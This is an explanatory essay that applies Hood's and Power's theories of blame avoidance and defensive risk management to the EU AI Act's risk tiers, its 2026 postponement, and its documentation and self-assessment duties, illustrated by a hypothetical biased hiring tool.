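# Defensive AI regulation: do risk-based AI rules deflect blame or reduce harm?

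## What did Hood and Power mean by defensive policy and defensive risk management?

Defensive regulation means rules, or ways of complying with them, whose main effect is to give regulators or firms a defence after harm has occurred. Many of the laws that governments are now writing for artificial intelligence sort AI systems by risk and require paperwork and a pre-sale check for the riskier ones. Such rules might reduce the harm that AI does to people. They might also, or instead, let an official or a company show after a disaster that everyone followed the procedure. It is hard to tell which they do more, because the same form can serve both purposes.

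The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It combines risk tiers, documentation duties and conformity assessment. Risk tiers are legal categories that set how strict the duties are for a class of systems. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and places almost no duties on most other software. (General-purpose models fall under separate rules.) Documentation duties rest mainly on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must record how the system works and how the provider controls the risks. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has lighter duties. Conformity assessment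 checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The provider usually does this itself, but in some cases an outside body does it. EU legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties.

Long before the AI Act, two British scholars had worked out how organisations come to protect themselves by such means. Christopher Hood studied public administration, and the British Academy's memoir of him lists blame avoidance among the subjects to which he made "early, decisive and original contributions". Michael Power's lecture to accountants, *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), described how organisations drift from managing the risks they are responsible for to managing the risks to themselves. Both men were writing about bodies such as auditors and ministries, so using their work to interpret the AI Act applies it to a new case.

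### Hood's policy strategies

Hood uses "blame avoidance" to mean acting, before or after a bad outcome, to limit the blame one may receive for it. His book *The Blame Game* (2011) divides it into three kinds, which Boerbaitz summarises in a review of the book. Presentational strategies try to shape what people perceive: officials spin the story, or stay quiet until it passes. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, as when a minister hands an unpopular decision to an independent board. Policy strategies limit blame through what an organisation does and the routines it follows.

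Regulation belongs mostly to the last kind. An agency can adopt a defensive routine years before anything goes wrong, and the routine will look like ordinary good administration to an outsider. Hood distinguishes four such strategies: protocolization, herding, individualization and abstinence.

Protocolization means replacing judgement with written procedures, so that officials can defend themselves by showing they followed them. Hood writes that formulae, algorithms and best-practice guides turn officials "into some approximation of robots" (quoted in Hansson, 2016, *Blame Avoidance in Government Communication*). British policing is an example. In his official 2008 review of the police, Ronnie Flanagan warned of a "growing culture of rule following" and traced it partly to a "just in case mentality", in which forces built their processes around the worst thing that could happen. Farrow (2024)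 studied the problem through fieldwork with one British force in *Processes of risk and blame in a police organisation*, and titled a section on paperwork "If it wasn't written down, then it didn't happen". The public loses officers' time to this, and officers sometimes make decisions that suit the form better than the person concerned.

Herding means deciding jointly, or doing what everyone else does, so that no single actor stands out. People who fear blame find "strength in numbers", as Hood puts it. Hansson found the habit even in the wording of the British Cabinet Office's 2014 guidance for government press officers. The guidance refers to "government communicators" as a single body, whose members must keep their distance from ministers "like all civil servants". This weakens accountability, because someone with a complaint about a misleading statement is left with a whole profession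 to blame instead of a particular person.

Individualization is nearly the opposite, in that managers arrange work so that a particular person is responsible for a bad outcome. Farrow reports that many police officers believe individuals are now held more responsible for errors and the organisation less. She argues that when a force calls its officers risk-averse, it places the burden of managing risk on them. After years of cuts and then a hiring drive, nearly 40% of officers had under five years' experience, up from 12% in 2014–15. Disciplining one of these recruits for a bad call assigns blame but doesn't fix the shortage of experience.

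Abstinence is avoiding blame by choosing not to provide a service, give advice or make a decision. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) describe a similar response, "service abandonment", in which public authorities stop issuing advice for fear of blame or a lawsuit, and small operators leave a market as the rules become more burdensome. The loss to the public is easy to miss because a service that nobody offers produces no failures to investigate.

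### Six British risk regimes

Hood's study with Henry Rothstein came a decade before the book and is the closest thing to a field test of these ideas. It examined how organisations respond when outsiders demand more openness from them, using six British "risk regulation regimes", each made up of all the bodies and rules that deal with one hazard: radon gas in homes, benzene from car exhausts, dangerous dogs, road accidents, pesticide residues in food and water, and child sex offenders released from prison. Only the benzene, pesticide and offender regimes had come under strong pressure to open up, so the findings about behaviour under pressure rest on three cases. Hood and Rothstein call their conclusions tentative.

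They began with three rival predictions. Organisations might comply, they might absorb the demand and reshape it to suit their own purposes with as little disturbance as possible, or they might retreat in stages, giving up their procedures first and their values only later. Each prediction fitted only part of what they saw. The value most consistent with the whole pattern was the wish to limit blame and liability, and they call the resulting changes "blame prevention reengineering". These included delay, flat rebuttal, excuses officials prepared in advance, reshuffled responsibilities and abandoned services. Protocolization appeared in all three regimes.

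The offender case shows how it comes about. Until the 1990s the British authorities had little systematic information about where released offenders lived. The Sex Offenders Act 1997 required the police to keep a register, which exposed them to a new risk of blame. If someone on the register attacked a child, people would ask what the police had known and done. Police, probation and welfare services adopted written checklists for assessing and managing each offender. Officially, the checklists were meant to improve decisions and direct scarce resources. Many of the people Hood and Rothstein interviewed said they were also meant to give officials a procedural defence if an offender struck again.

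Fear of blame also affected the results of the assessments. Local police and probation officials were cautious to protect themselves, so they classed many offenders as "high risk". This increased the burden on some councils and housing bodies. A few councils refused to house such people at all, and central government eventually created secure accommodation inside a prison for the handful whom nobody would take.

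In food safety, companies developed checklists to support a legal defence. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a business that has sold unsafe food can escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised "due diligence". Regulators moved towards what Hood and Rothstein call "control of control", in which they oversaw the companies' own checks and so were less directly responsible for any contaminated food. The defensiveness was milder in benzene regulation, where a local council that missed the national air-quality target could answer its critics, or a court, by pointing to its action plan for meeting the target.

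A company must take precautions to rely on a due-diligence defence. If the precautions that courts accept also keep pesticide off lettuce, the defence gives companies an incentive to protect their customers rather than a loophole. The study cannot settle whether that happened, because it was designed to describe how organisations respond to pressure and did not measure how the checklists affected pesticide residues or reoffending.

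Hood (2007) later argued in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* that when officials want to avoid blame, a demand for openness may have no effect, cause side-effects, or even produce the opposite of what reformers wanted. Where the problem is serious, he suggested, something other than the "bureaucratic" kind of transparency may be necessary.

### Power on primary and secondary risk

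Power came to a similar worry through accounting. Companies hire auditors to control the risk that their financial statements are materially wrong, which Power calls the primary risk. The auditors may also lose money and their reputation if the accounts prove false. He calls this the secondary risk, and limiting it is secondary risk management. One of his examples is that audit firms choose their clients with increasing care. Turning away a doubtful company makes the audit firm safer but doesn't make that company's accounts more accurate.

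The distinction applies to any organization that manages risks for others. For an employer that screens job applicants with software, the primary risk is that the software discriminates against some of them, and the secondary risk is a lawsuit or bad press for the employer.

In Power's account, the shift from one to the other starts with a failure. Governments respond by extending internal control, the systems through which an organisation checks itself. After the collapse of Enron, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the United States required directors to evaluate their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on them. Such controls produce documents that an auditor can follow, and they assign responsibility for each kind of risk. As the steps become more detailed, staff worry more about being seen not to comply and have less attention left for the original danger.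 They also take precautions against legal threats that are partly imaginary. Because an outsider can always second-guess a judgement, staff come to rely instead on a process they can defend.

Defensive risk management may turn one problem into another. After the British doctor Harold Shipman murdered his patients, Power notes, the authorities treated the murders as a problem with the systems for registering and monitoring doctors. He sees the same loss of substance in university references. Out of caution, referees now write such bland references that employers hire from a small industry of consultants to find out about applicants.

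Each regulation is reasonable on its own, and Power thinks it "completely rational" for a teacher, lawyer or doctor to protect themselves against blame. The combined effect is harmful because professionals hide their real opinions or wrap them in disclaimers, so people cannot get an expert's judgement when they need to rely on it. It is also not rational for any one firm or profession to stop first, because it would give up its defences while everyone else kept theirs.

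Power therefore proposes a political remedy, a "politics of uncertainty" in which people can say beforehand that failure is possible and accept afterwards that it does not always deserve blame. A judgement that was reasonable at the time would remain defensible even if it turned out wrong, though outright rogues would still be held to account. He thinks reforming liability law alone would reduce defensiveness only slightly, because defensive habits are now part of how organisations operate.

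Power observes that some regulators have begun to announce that risk-based regulation, which concentrates inspection where the risks seem highest, cannot prevent every failure. He treats these announcements as a way of managing the regulator's reputation, but regulators would also be expected to make them under a politics of uncertainty, and he later mentions them with some approval. Whether such a statement is candid or merely an excuse presumably depends on what the regulator does next. Power also acknowledges that the public may refuse to listen, because a failure that might be tolerable as a statistic, such as the collapse of the insurer Equitable Life, was a catastrophe for a great many people.

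Power argues from examples in the lecture. He describes his own reading of twenty years of accountancy magazines as impressionistic, and he offers no measure of how much time or money has moved from primary to secondary risk. The mechanism is plausible, and many people who work in large organisations will recognise it, but one would have to study a given industry to find out how strong it is there.

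### Motive and effect

Boerbaitz argues, against Hood, that blame avoidance is hard to prove. A researcher must either uncover what officials really wanted or infer it from the consequences of what they did. Officials can usually give a respectable reason for their actions. A director who delegates decisions, for example, can say that specialists decide better than head office. That is often true, but the delegation also shields the director if something goes wrong.

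Farrow got closer to the motive than most by watching officers at work in several departments. She chose observation partly because people tend to give socially acceptable answers in interviews. She concluded that many activities described as risk aversion are really forms of blame avoidance. The organisation and its officers each called the other risk-averse, which let both explain problems as beyond their control. Her evidence comes from a single police force, and officers may behave differently when a researcher is in the car. Officials told Hood and Rothstein what the checklists were for, but we can't count on legislators or compliance departments to be as candid.

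Even when the motive is clearly to avoid blame, a policy may still help manage risk. The agencies that managed released offenders began to make decisions jointly, a fairly pure form of herding that limited the blame any one of them would face after a tragedy. But to decide jointly they had to exchange information, which they had rarely done before, and they increasingly brought in trusted voluntary organisations. Hood and Rothstein treat the better flow of information as a real aid to managing the risk, whatever the agencies intended.

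Drinking water is a more complicated case. In the 1980s English tap water often breached the European limit for pesticides, and ministers advised suppliers that they did not have to observe it. In 1989 the government privatised the industry in England and Wales, which ended its direct responsibility for the supply. It then had less to hide and could be more open. The new companies had to monitor residues and disclose the results. They spent about £2 billion on compliance and generally came to meet the limit. Shifting the blame had helped to get the law obeyed. Whether it improved health is less clear, because the government's scientific advice was that most of the breaches posed no hazard. The companies' customers, who could not switch supplier, paid the full cost of compliance.

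Defensive routines can also fail to protect the people who use them from blame. In June 2017, London traffic wardens issued £130 fines to cars caught up in the London Bridge attack, and the outrage fell on the people who had applied the rule. Hansson also points out that guideline writers can word their commands so loosely that officials keep most of their discretion, yet can still claim they had no choice. He does not think protocolization or herding is wicked in itself, and he thinks officials generally mean well when they cite the rules.

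Power raises a similar objection to his own argument. For a firm whose main asset is its reputation, primary and secondary risk may be nearly the same, because the surest way to avoid a scandal over a dangerous product is to sell a safe one. He answers that the two risks still differ for individuals inside the firm, who bear the blame personally. That seems right, and it suggests that the risks diverge when a person or a firm can escape blame more easily by producing a record than by preventing the harm.

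The motive behind a rule, whether defensive or public-spirited, does not prove whether the rule is useful. The rule should be judged by its effect on the primary risk, such as whether the checklist changes how closely anyone watches a dangerous offender, or whether a conformity assessment keeps a discriminatory hiring tool off the market.

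## How could risk tiers protect regulators from blame?

EU legislators used the AI Act's risk tiers to decide in advance which AI systems public authorities would have to monitor. The tiers help an authority with few inspectors decide where to send them. They also help the authority explain why it wasn't monitoring a system that hurt someone.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act bans the practices in its top tier. For example, companies may not scrape facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for narrow purposes, such as searching for a victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and only after a judge or an independent authority approves.

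A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, a list under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entries under these headings are specific. The insurance entry covers life and health policies but not car insurance, and the credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A provider can exempt a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk.

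The transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes apply whether or not a system is also high-risk. Software outside every tier must still comply with data-protection and consumer law. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, trace how the tiers took shape. In 2019, an expert group convened by the Commission recommended a risk-based approach, with extra precaution where AI threatened substantial harm. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 had two categories, high-risk and everything else. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 added the bans and the transparency tier, and Parliament and the Council then negotiated which AI systems belonged in each tier. The official justification throughout was proportionality, meaning that stricter rules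 should apply to greater risks.

Kaminski and Selbst (2025) argue in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that almost all of the Act's bans can be traced to particular news stories, such as reports of social scoring in China or of the company Clearview AI scraping photographs of faces.

### Which failures are tolerable

When legislators left car-insurance pricing off the high-risk list, they accepted that it might hurt some people and that no authority would have required the Act's checks first. They also accepted some harm from high-risk systems. A provider must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged acceptable". Smuha and Yeung object that the provider makes this judgement, although the people who would suffer the harm might judge quite differently.

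Enforcement is also selective. Authorities step in after a high-risk system is on sale, when they have reason to suspect a problem, and do not routinely inspect or license systems beforehand. Smuha and Yeung describe them as "twice-removed" from most of the work of compliance. An authority could therefore carry out its duties properly without ever examining a system that later harms people.

Power argues that regulators protect their reputations by announcing that they cannot prevent every failure. A published risk tier is such an announcement with the force of law. Suppose a bank's faulty fraud detector locks thousands of customers out of their accounts. The AI authority can reply that Parliament and the Council left fraud detection out of the high-risk list in 2024. This reply is more convincing than an excuse officials invent afterwards, because the list existed before the harm.

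This defence may still fail once there are victims, as Power recognised in the case of Equitable Life. A customer who can't pay the rent because of a fraud detector will not care that such systems are low-risk on average, and neither will a journalist who interviews her. For example, before the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) spent little time on bank failure, which it thought improbable, and was busy with the mis-selling of financial products. Parliament abolished the FSA after the crisis.

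*Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) covers the FSA and other regulators, drawing on about a decade of interviews, mostly with British officials. Baldwin and Black found that a regulator's choice of risks depends on how its staff think about risk, on practical constraints such as money and legal powers, and on its need to keep the trust of politicians and the public. Ireland's environmental regulator, for example, treated smells as a risk worth attention because so many people complained about them. It first ranked the risks from septic tanks on operational grounds, but political accountability then overrode the ranking.

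Baldwin and Black also draw on Hood's work to argue that officials consider who might be blamed when they decide which risks to take responsibility for. This supports blame as one motive among several. It does not show how much blame matters compared with money or law, and the study focuses more on how regulators rank risks than on why they adopted risk-based regulation. Some of its examples also have explanations that don't involve blame. British environmental regulators get part of their income from licence fees paid by the sites they oversee, which gives them a reason to visit those sites regardless of press criticism.

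A legal category can also stop officials from noticing a danger. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, investigators found that nobody in the planning or regulatory system had considered what an explosion would do to people living nearby. This was in nobody's mandate, so each official could truthfully say it was not their job. Officials could overlook the dangers of an AI use in the same way if it falls between two entries in Annex III.

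### Hood's strategies in the Act

Any reading of the Act through Hood's strategies is an inference, and they fit it unevenly.

The fixed lists resemble protocolization because an official can decide whether a tool needs scrutiny by looking up its use instead of estimating how much damage it might do. The Commission can add uses under the eight headings, but only the legislature can add a heading, so the Commission can tell some critics that it had no power to act. The training threshold for general-purpose models works similarly. Smuha and Yeung call it rather arbitrary, since models below it can also pose serious risks to society, but an official can still easily defend a decision by showing that they applied the threshold.

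But the legislators also left the Commission much discretion. It can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, and it must assess every year whether the bans and Annex III need changing. It could get any of these decisions wrong in public. Officials who cared only about avoiding blame would presumably have preferred a list they couldn't change.

Herding is easier to see, because responsibility for high-risk systems is spread across the Commission and its AI Office, a board of national representatives, the national authorities, and CEN and CENELEC, the private European bodies that write the technical standards. In Finland alone, a draft law of October 2024 named ten existing agencies as authorities. If a hiring tool met the standard and still discriminated, the national authority could blame the standard, the standards bodies could say they had followed the Commission's request,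 and the Commission could say enforcement was a national matter.

Leaving the technical content to private bodies also resembles Hood's agency strategy, in which politicians hand an awkward decision to someone else. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning a legal shell around standards that others write. But the Commission still bears some responsibility for those standards. It can reject one that protects fundamental rights poorly and write its own "common specifications" instead, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

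The term "abstinence" fits only loosely, because legislators never regulated car-insurance software and so have not withdrawn anything. The effect on the authority is similar, since it cannot make mistakes in checks it is not required to do. The Act is also meant to make the rules uniform across the EU, and Smuha and Yeung point out that this in principle prevents member states from covering the omissions with their own laws.

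### The 2026 postponement

Hood and Rothstein found that British regulators under pressure sometimes resorted to delay, and the AI Act now has a delay too. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. CEN and CENELEC were supposed to have standards ready well before then, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In November the Commission proposed a postponement, which experts and members of the European Parliament regretted, according to Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

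The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. Accounts of its adoption date differ because Parliament voted in June and the Council approved the text later that month, but the Official Journal dates it 8 July 2026. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

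The official reason for the postponement was that standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities were all late, so starting on time would have cost companies more than was justified. That is weaker than claiming that companies could not comply. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, notes that the standards are voluntary and that a provider can show compliance in other ways. The law does need national authorities to enforce it, and many governments had not finished setting them up, so she thinks the governments' lateness mattered more than the missing standards. It also gave them a reason to welcome the postponement, since nobody can accuse them of failing to enforce duties that do not yet apply.

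The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She traces the Act's faults to its design. The same standards have to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, so one that works in a hospital may mean very little in a school. Few notified bodies, the outside organisations that states authorise to assess products, can assess a product under several EU laws at once. A later date solves neither problem, and a provider waiting for a standard today may still be waiting in December 2027. Raposo also thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that unclear rules favour companies with plenty of lawyers.

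For the public, the delay means companies can sell hiring tools without the Act's checks for another sixteen months, and in some cases much longer. A provider that puts a model of system on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale years later with the same design and no assessment.

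The Commission could instead have written common specifications itself. It would then have been answerable for their content, so it would have preferred to wait if it wanted to avoid blame. But it would also have waited if it simply lacked the staff and expertise to write them in time.

Other parts of the amendment are hard to explain as blame avoidance. The European Parliament and Council openly gave the national authorities' lateness as a reason for the delay. They set fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready, so another delay will be obvious. They also put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a national authority asks the office to act against one of these systems, the office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. These rules are close to the opposite of herding, because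 they make it clear to the public whom to blame.

They also added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. Raposo praises the ban on non-consensual sexual images for dealing with a specific, demonstrable problem.

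### Other reasons for the tiers

Proportionality is a good reason to have tiers. No authority can examine every piece of software, and the EU treaties require legislation to go no further than its purpose demands. But proportionality explains less well where the Act draws the lines between tiers. A list based on risk would weigh evidence of harm against the benefits of each use, yet the Commission acknowledged when it proposed the Act that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Annex III also sorts systems by typical use instead of case by case, so a tool that only finds duplicate files can be listed because of the sector it serves, and its provider then has to document why it should be exempt. Someone who favours risk-based regulation can still think the Act departs from it in these respects. The Commission could correct some of these problems by revising the list as evidence comes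 in. Fear of blame also need not be the cause of the oddly drawn lines, since a three-way negotiation between EU institutions would produce some anyway.

The single market explains more of the Act's detail. The EU has no general power to legislate on human rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to remove barriers to trade between member states. Fixed categories and uniform duties let a company sell the same system in all 27 countries. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act's stated purpose gives the uptake of AI the same weight as protection from it, and they suggest that the EU may have wanted above all to attract AI business. If so, the Act regulates most systems lightly more to attract that business than out of caution.

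Since 1985, EU product laws have typically set broad safety requirements and left the details to standards bodies, and many manufacturers certify their own goods. The Commission borrowed this system for the Act from the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. The parts of the Act that look most like passing responsibility to others therefore predate public anger about algorithms by decades, and were originally meant to open up trade. But this history doesn't explain why the Commission kept the system for policing and asylum, despite extensive criticism. Kaminski and Selbst call it "downright bizarre" to leave decisions about fundamental rights to private standards bodies.

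Political pressure on the EU to deregulate is another possible explanation for the postponement. According to an analysis on the European law site Jean-Monnet-Saar, the Commission's proposal responded to a political narrative that there must be less regulation and to specific complaints that stakeholders had raised in workshops. Politicians who announce "simplification" may be seeking credit from business rather than avoiding blame.

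These explanations cover most of what blame avoidance would explain, and they assume less about officials' private motives. Blame avoidance would become more plausible if minutes or interviews showed negotiators discussing who would have to answer for a scandal, as Hood and Rothstein's interviewees did about the offender checklists. The Commission's yearly reviews of Annex III offer another test. Suppose the Commission receives solid evidence that an unlisted use is hurting people and has the power to add that use, but waits until newspapers report on the victims. Proportionality would not explain the delay, and neither would the single market, since a new entry would apply in every member state at once.

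If the standards are ready and the authorities are staffed by December 2027, but legislators postpone the duties again, the official reason for the first delay will look much weaker. Industry lobbying could still explain a second delay, so researchers would also have to find out who asked for it.

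## How could documentation and conformity assessment protect firms from blame?

A company must document a high-risk AI system extensively before selling it. An invented case shows how those records could help the company find faults, and also help it defend itself if the system later hurt someone.

Suppose a small software company launches a CV-screening tool that ranks job applicants in January 2028, a month after the postponed duties begin. A supermarket chain buys it to help choose store managers. The tool learned from records of past hires, and it marks people down for gaps in employment. Many applicants with gaps are women who spent time at home with children, so the tool ranks them below men who would do the job no better.

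### The paperwork before the sale

The provider first works out which tier the tool belongs to. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives automated job matching and ranking as an example of a high-risk use. In a worked example about a job agency, the Commission says that leaving the final choice to a recruiter does not exempt the tool, because the tool directly affects which candidates the agency refers to employers. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person is also not enough to change the classification, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

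The provider then opens a risk management file, where it lists the foreseeable risks, including discrimination, and records what it did about each. It updates the file for as long as the tool is in use. It must also examine its training data for bias. To find out whether the tool treats ethnic minorities or disabled people worse, the provider may need to know who belongs to those groups, but data-protection law restricts the use of such information. The European Parliament and Council allow its use for this purpose under strict conditions, for example when synthetic data would not work.

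The technical documentation describes the tool's design, data and tests, including any measures of discriminatory impact. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, and the provider keeps the documentation for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The tool must also log its operation automatically, and the provider and the supermarket must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

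The provider has to design the tool so that a person can oversee it and disregard its rankings. The supermarket must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Finally, the provider assesses the tool against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on it and registers it in an EU database. By signing the declaration, the provider accepts responsibility for the tool's compliance.

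### Who checks the work

Nobody outside the company has to assess this tool before it goes on sale. Under *Article 43* of the Act (European Commission online copy), providers assess their own systems for seven of the eight Annex III headings, including those that cover employment, education, credit, policing and asylum.

The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, or a public market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The 2026 amendment didn't change these rules, but it did change those for AI inside products such as medical devices, which follow the assessment procedure in the law for that product. A manufacturer that could already certify its own product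 under that law doesn't need an outside assessor just because it adds AI, provided it also applies standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three steps of self-assessment. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies, and checks that its development process matches that documentation. It could do all of this in good faith and still miss the problem with employment gaps because nobody had thought to test for it.

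The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven headings. Before it does, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to take on the work. After a scandal, people could reasonably ask why it hadn't used this power.

### What each party could plead

Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and a newspaper finds that the supermarket's shortlists contain very few mothers.

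The provider can produce a file showing that it compared the average scores of men and women, found a small difference and recorded why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It can also show that it instructed customers to monitor the results. If it sold the tool for office jobs, it can add that the supermarket used the tool for something else. If it built the tool on another company's language model, it can blame that company too, although the amended Act requires a written agreement on what information and technical help a supplier must give.

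The supermarket can reply that it bought a CE-marked product, followed the instructions and appointed a trained recruiter to oversee it. It could have checked the product for bias itself. The amended Act lets deployers use sensitive data for such checks, but states that this permission does not oblige them to check.

The recruiter never saw the CVs of the women at the bottom of the list, and she can say that 2,000 people applied and that the procedure required her to read the top hundred.

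The first two pleas are protocolization, since each company defends itself by showing that it followed the steps. The oversight duty also invites individualization. The supermarket has to choose a person to oversee the tool, and her name will be on record if it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching her phone, but American accident investigators also criticised how Uber had supervised its drivers.

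The Act's fines would fall on the companies rather than the recruiter, though her employer could still discipline her. But the duty gives her a defence. If the supermarket allowed her thirty seconds for each CV, or complained whenever she overruled the tool, she can say it never gave her the authority or support the law requires. Managers who want to blame her would first have to show that she could have done the job properly.

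That may be difficult to show. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues argued that AI systems often produce too many results for people to check each one, and that rare failures may not turn up even in a representative sample. They thought human oversight was useful only when faults are systematic and someone notices the pattern. The supermarket's problem is systematic, so the recruiter could find it by comparing how many men and women reach the shortlist, but she is unlikely to find it by reading CVs one at a time. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a study of oversight in public services, criticised the draft Act for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. Clearer instructions would help the recruiter do better work, but they would also make it easier to blame her when she didn't follow them.

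### Compliance as cover

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that US civil rights law prohibited employers from discriminating but left it unclear what they had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as good practice. Some of these changed how employers treated people, while others were symbolic compliance, which signalled obedience without necessarily changing anything.

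Edelman was mainly concerned that judges, who saw the same structures in case after case, came to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases in which a judge inferred from the mere presence of a policy or procedure that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. Such deference became more common over time, so companies had in effect helped to write the legal test used to judge them.

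This is stronger evidence than an anecdote about one company's compliance department, but it concerns American judges and a different body of law. It also doesn't show that the procedures were useless, since a grievance procedure can help employees even if judges give it too much weight.

The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman extended the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws leave companies to interpret broad terms, and companies respond with privacy officers, impact assessments and records of what they do with data. Waldman also pointed to vendors that sell software for producing these records. A vendor can design its product around whatever is easiest to document, and its customers may then see privacy law as a set of forms to fill in.

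The AI Act could go the same way. American employers invented their structures and judges accepted them later, whereas EU legislators required the risk file and the quality management system, so a company that creates them is doing what the law says. The danger is that an authority or a judge will stop there and never ask whether the tool discriminates. No court has had to decide this question, because the duties don't apply yet.

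### Avoiding the duties altogether

A company might prefer to escape the paperwork. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count as avoision, the conduct must comply with the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose, and make economic sense for the company. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add 17% to development costs, so the economic motive is plausible.

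They sort the methods into three groups. In the first, the company stays outside the Act's scope. It might add a "veneer" of human review and argue that the tool is no longer autonomous enough to count as an AI system, or run the tool abroad and have a person there send its decisions to Europe. In the second, the company claims an exemption, such as by presenting commercial work as scientific research. In the third, it accepts that the Act applies but seeks a lighter category. It might market a specialised tool as a general-purpose model, or define the intended use so narrowly that any customer who uses it differently takes over the provider's duties.

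Several of these would work badly for the CV tool. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that makes recommendations, so leaving the final click to a recruiter probably doesn't take the tool out of scope. The open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems. The narrow intended use is more promising, because it reduces what the provider has to test and the provider can later cite it in its defence. Microsoft has already made a similar argument in data protection, where it said that a school, rather than Microsoft, was responsible for telling students about their data.

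Yew and colleagues say that much of this is hypothetical. They found little documented avoision under the Act, which was new, and relied on examples from other fields. Chrysler, for instance, designed a car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. They also accept that courts may close some gaps. Their taxonomy is a good guide to where regulators should look, but it doesn't show how many companies will try these methods.

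### What compliance is worth in court

A provider that builds its tool to a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The provider then doesn't have to prove each point, which will be valuable once the delayed standards are available. But the presumption applies only to the Act's own requirements. A market surveillance authority can still order changes to a system that complies with the Act if the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

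The presumption also does not give anyone immunity from a claim for damages. The rejected applicant would probably sue the supermarket under EU equality law, which prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can justify it. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that compensation for sex discrimination in hiring cannot depend on whether the employer was at fault. The supermarket might persuade a newspaper that it was not to blame because it bought a CE-marked tool, but that is not a defence to the claim. The documents could still help either side argue over whether penalising gaps was justified.

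The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive would help a warehouse worker crushed by an AI-controlled robot, but it wouldn't help the applicant much. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble excludes discrimination by itself as a ground for liability.

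That worker would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier. Once the worker has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

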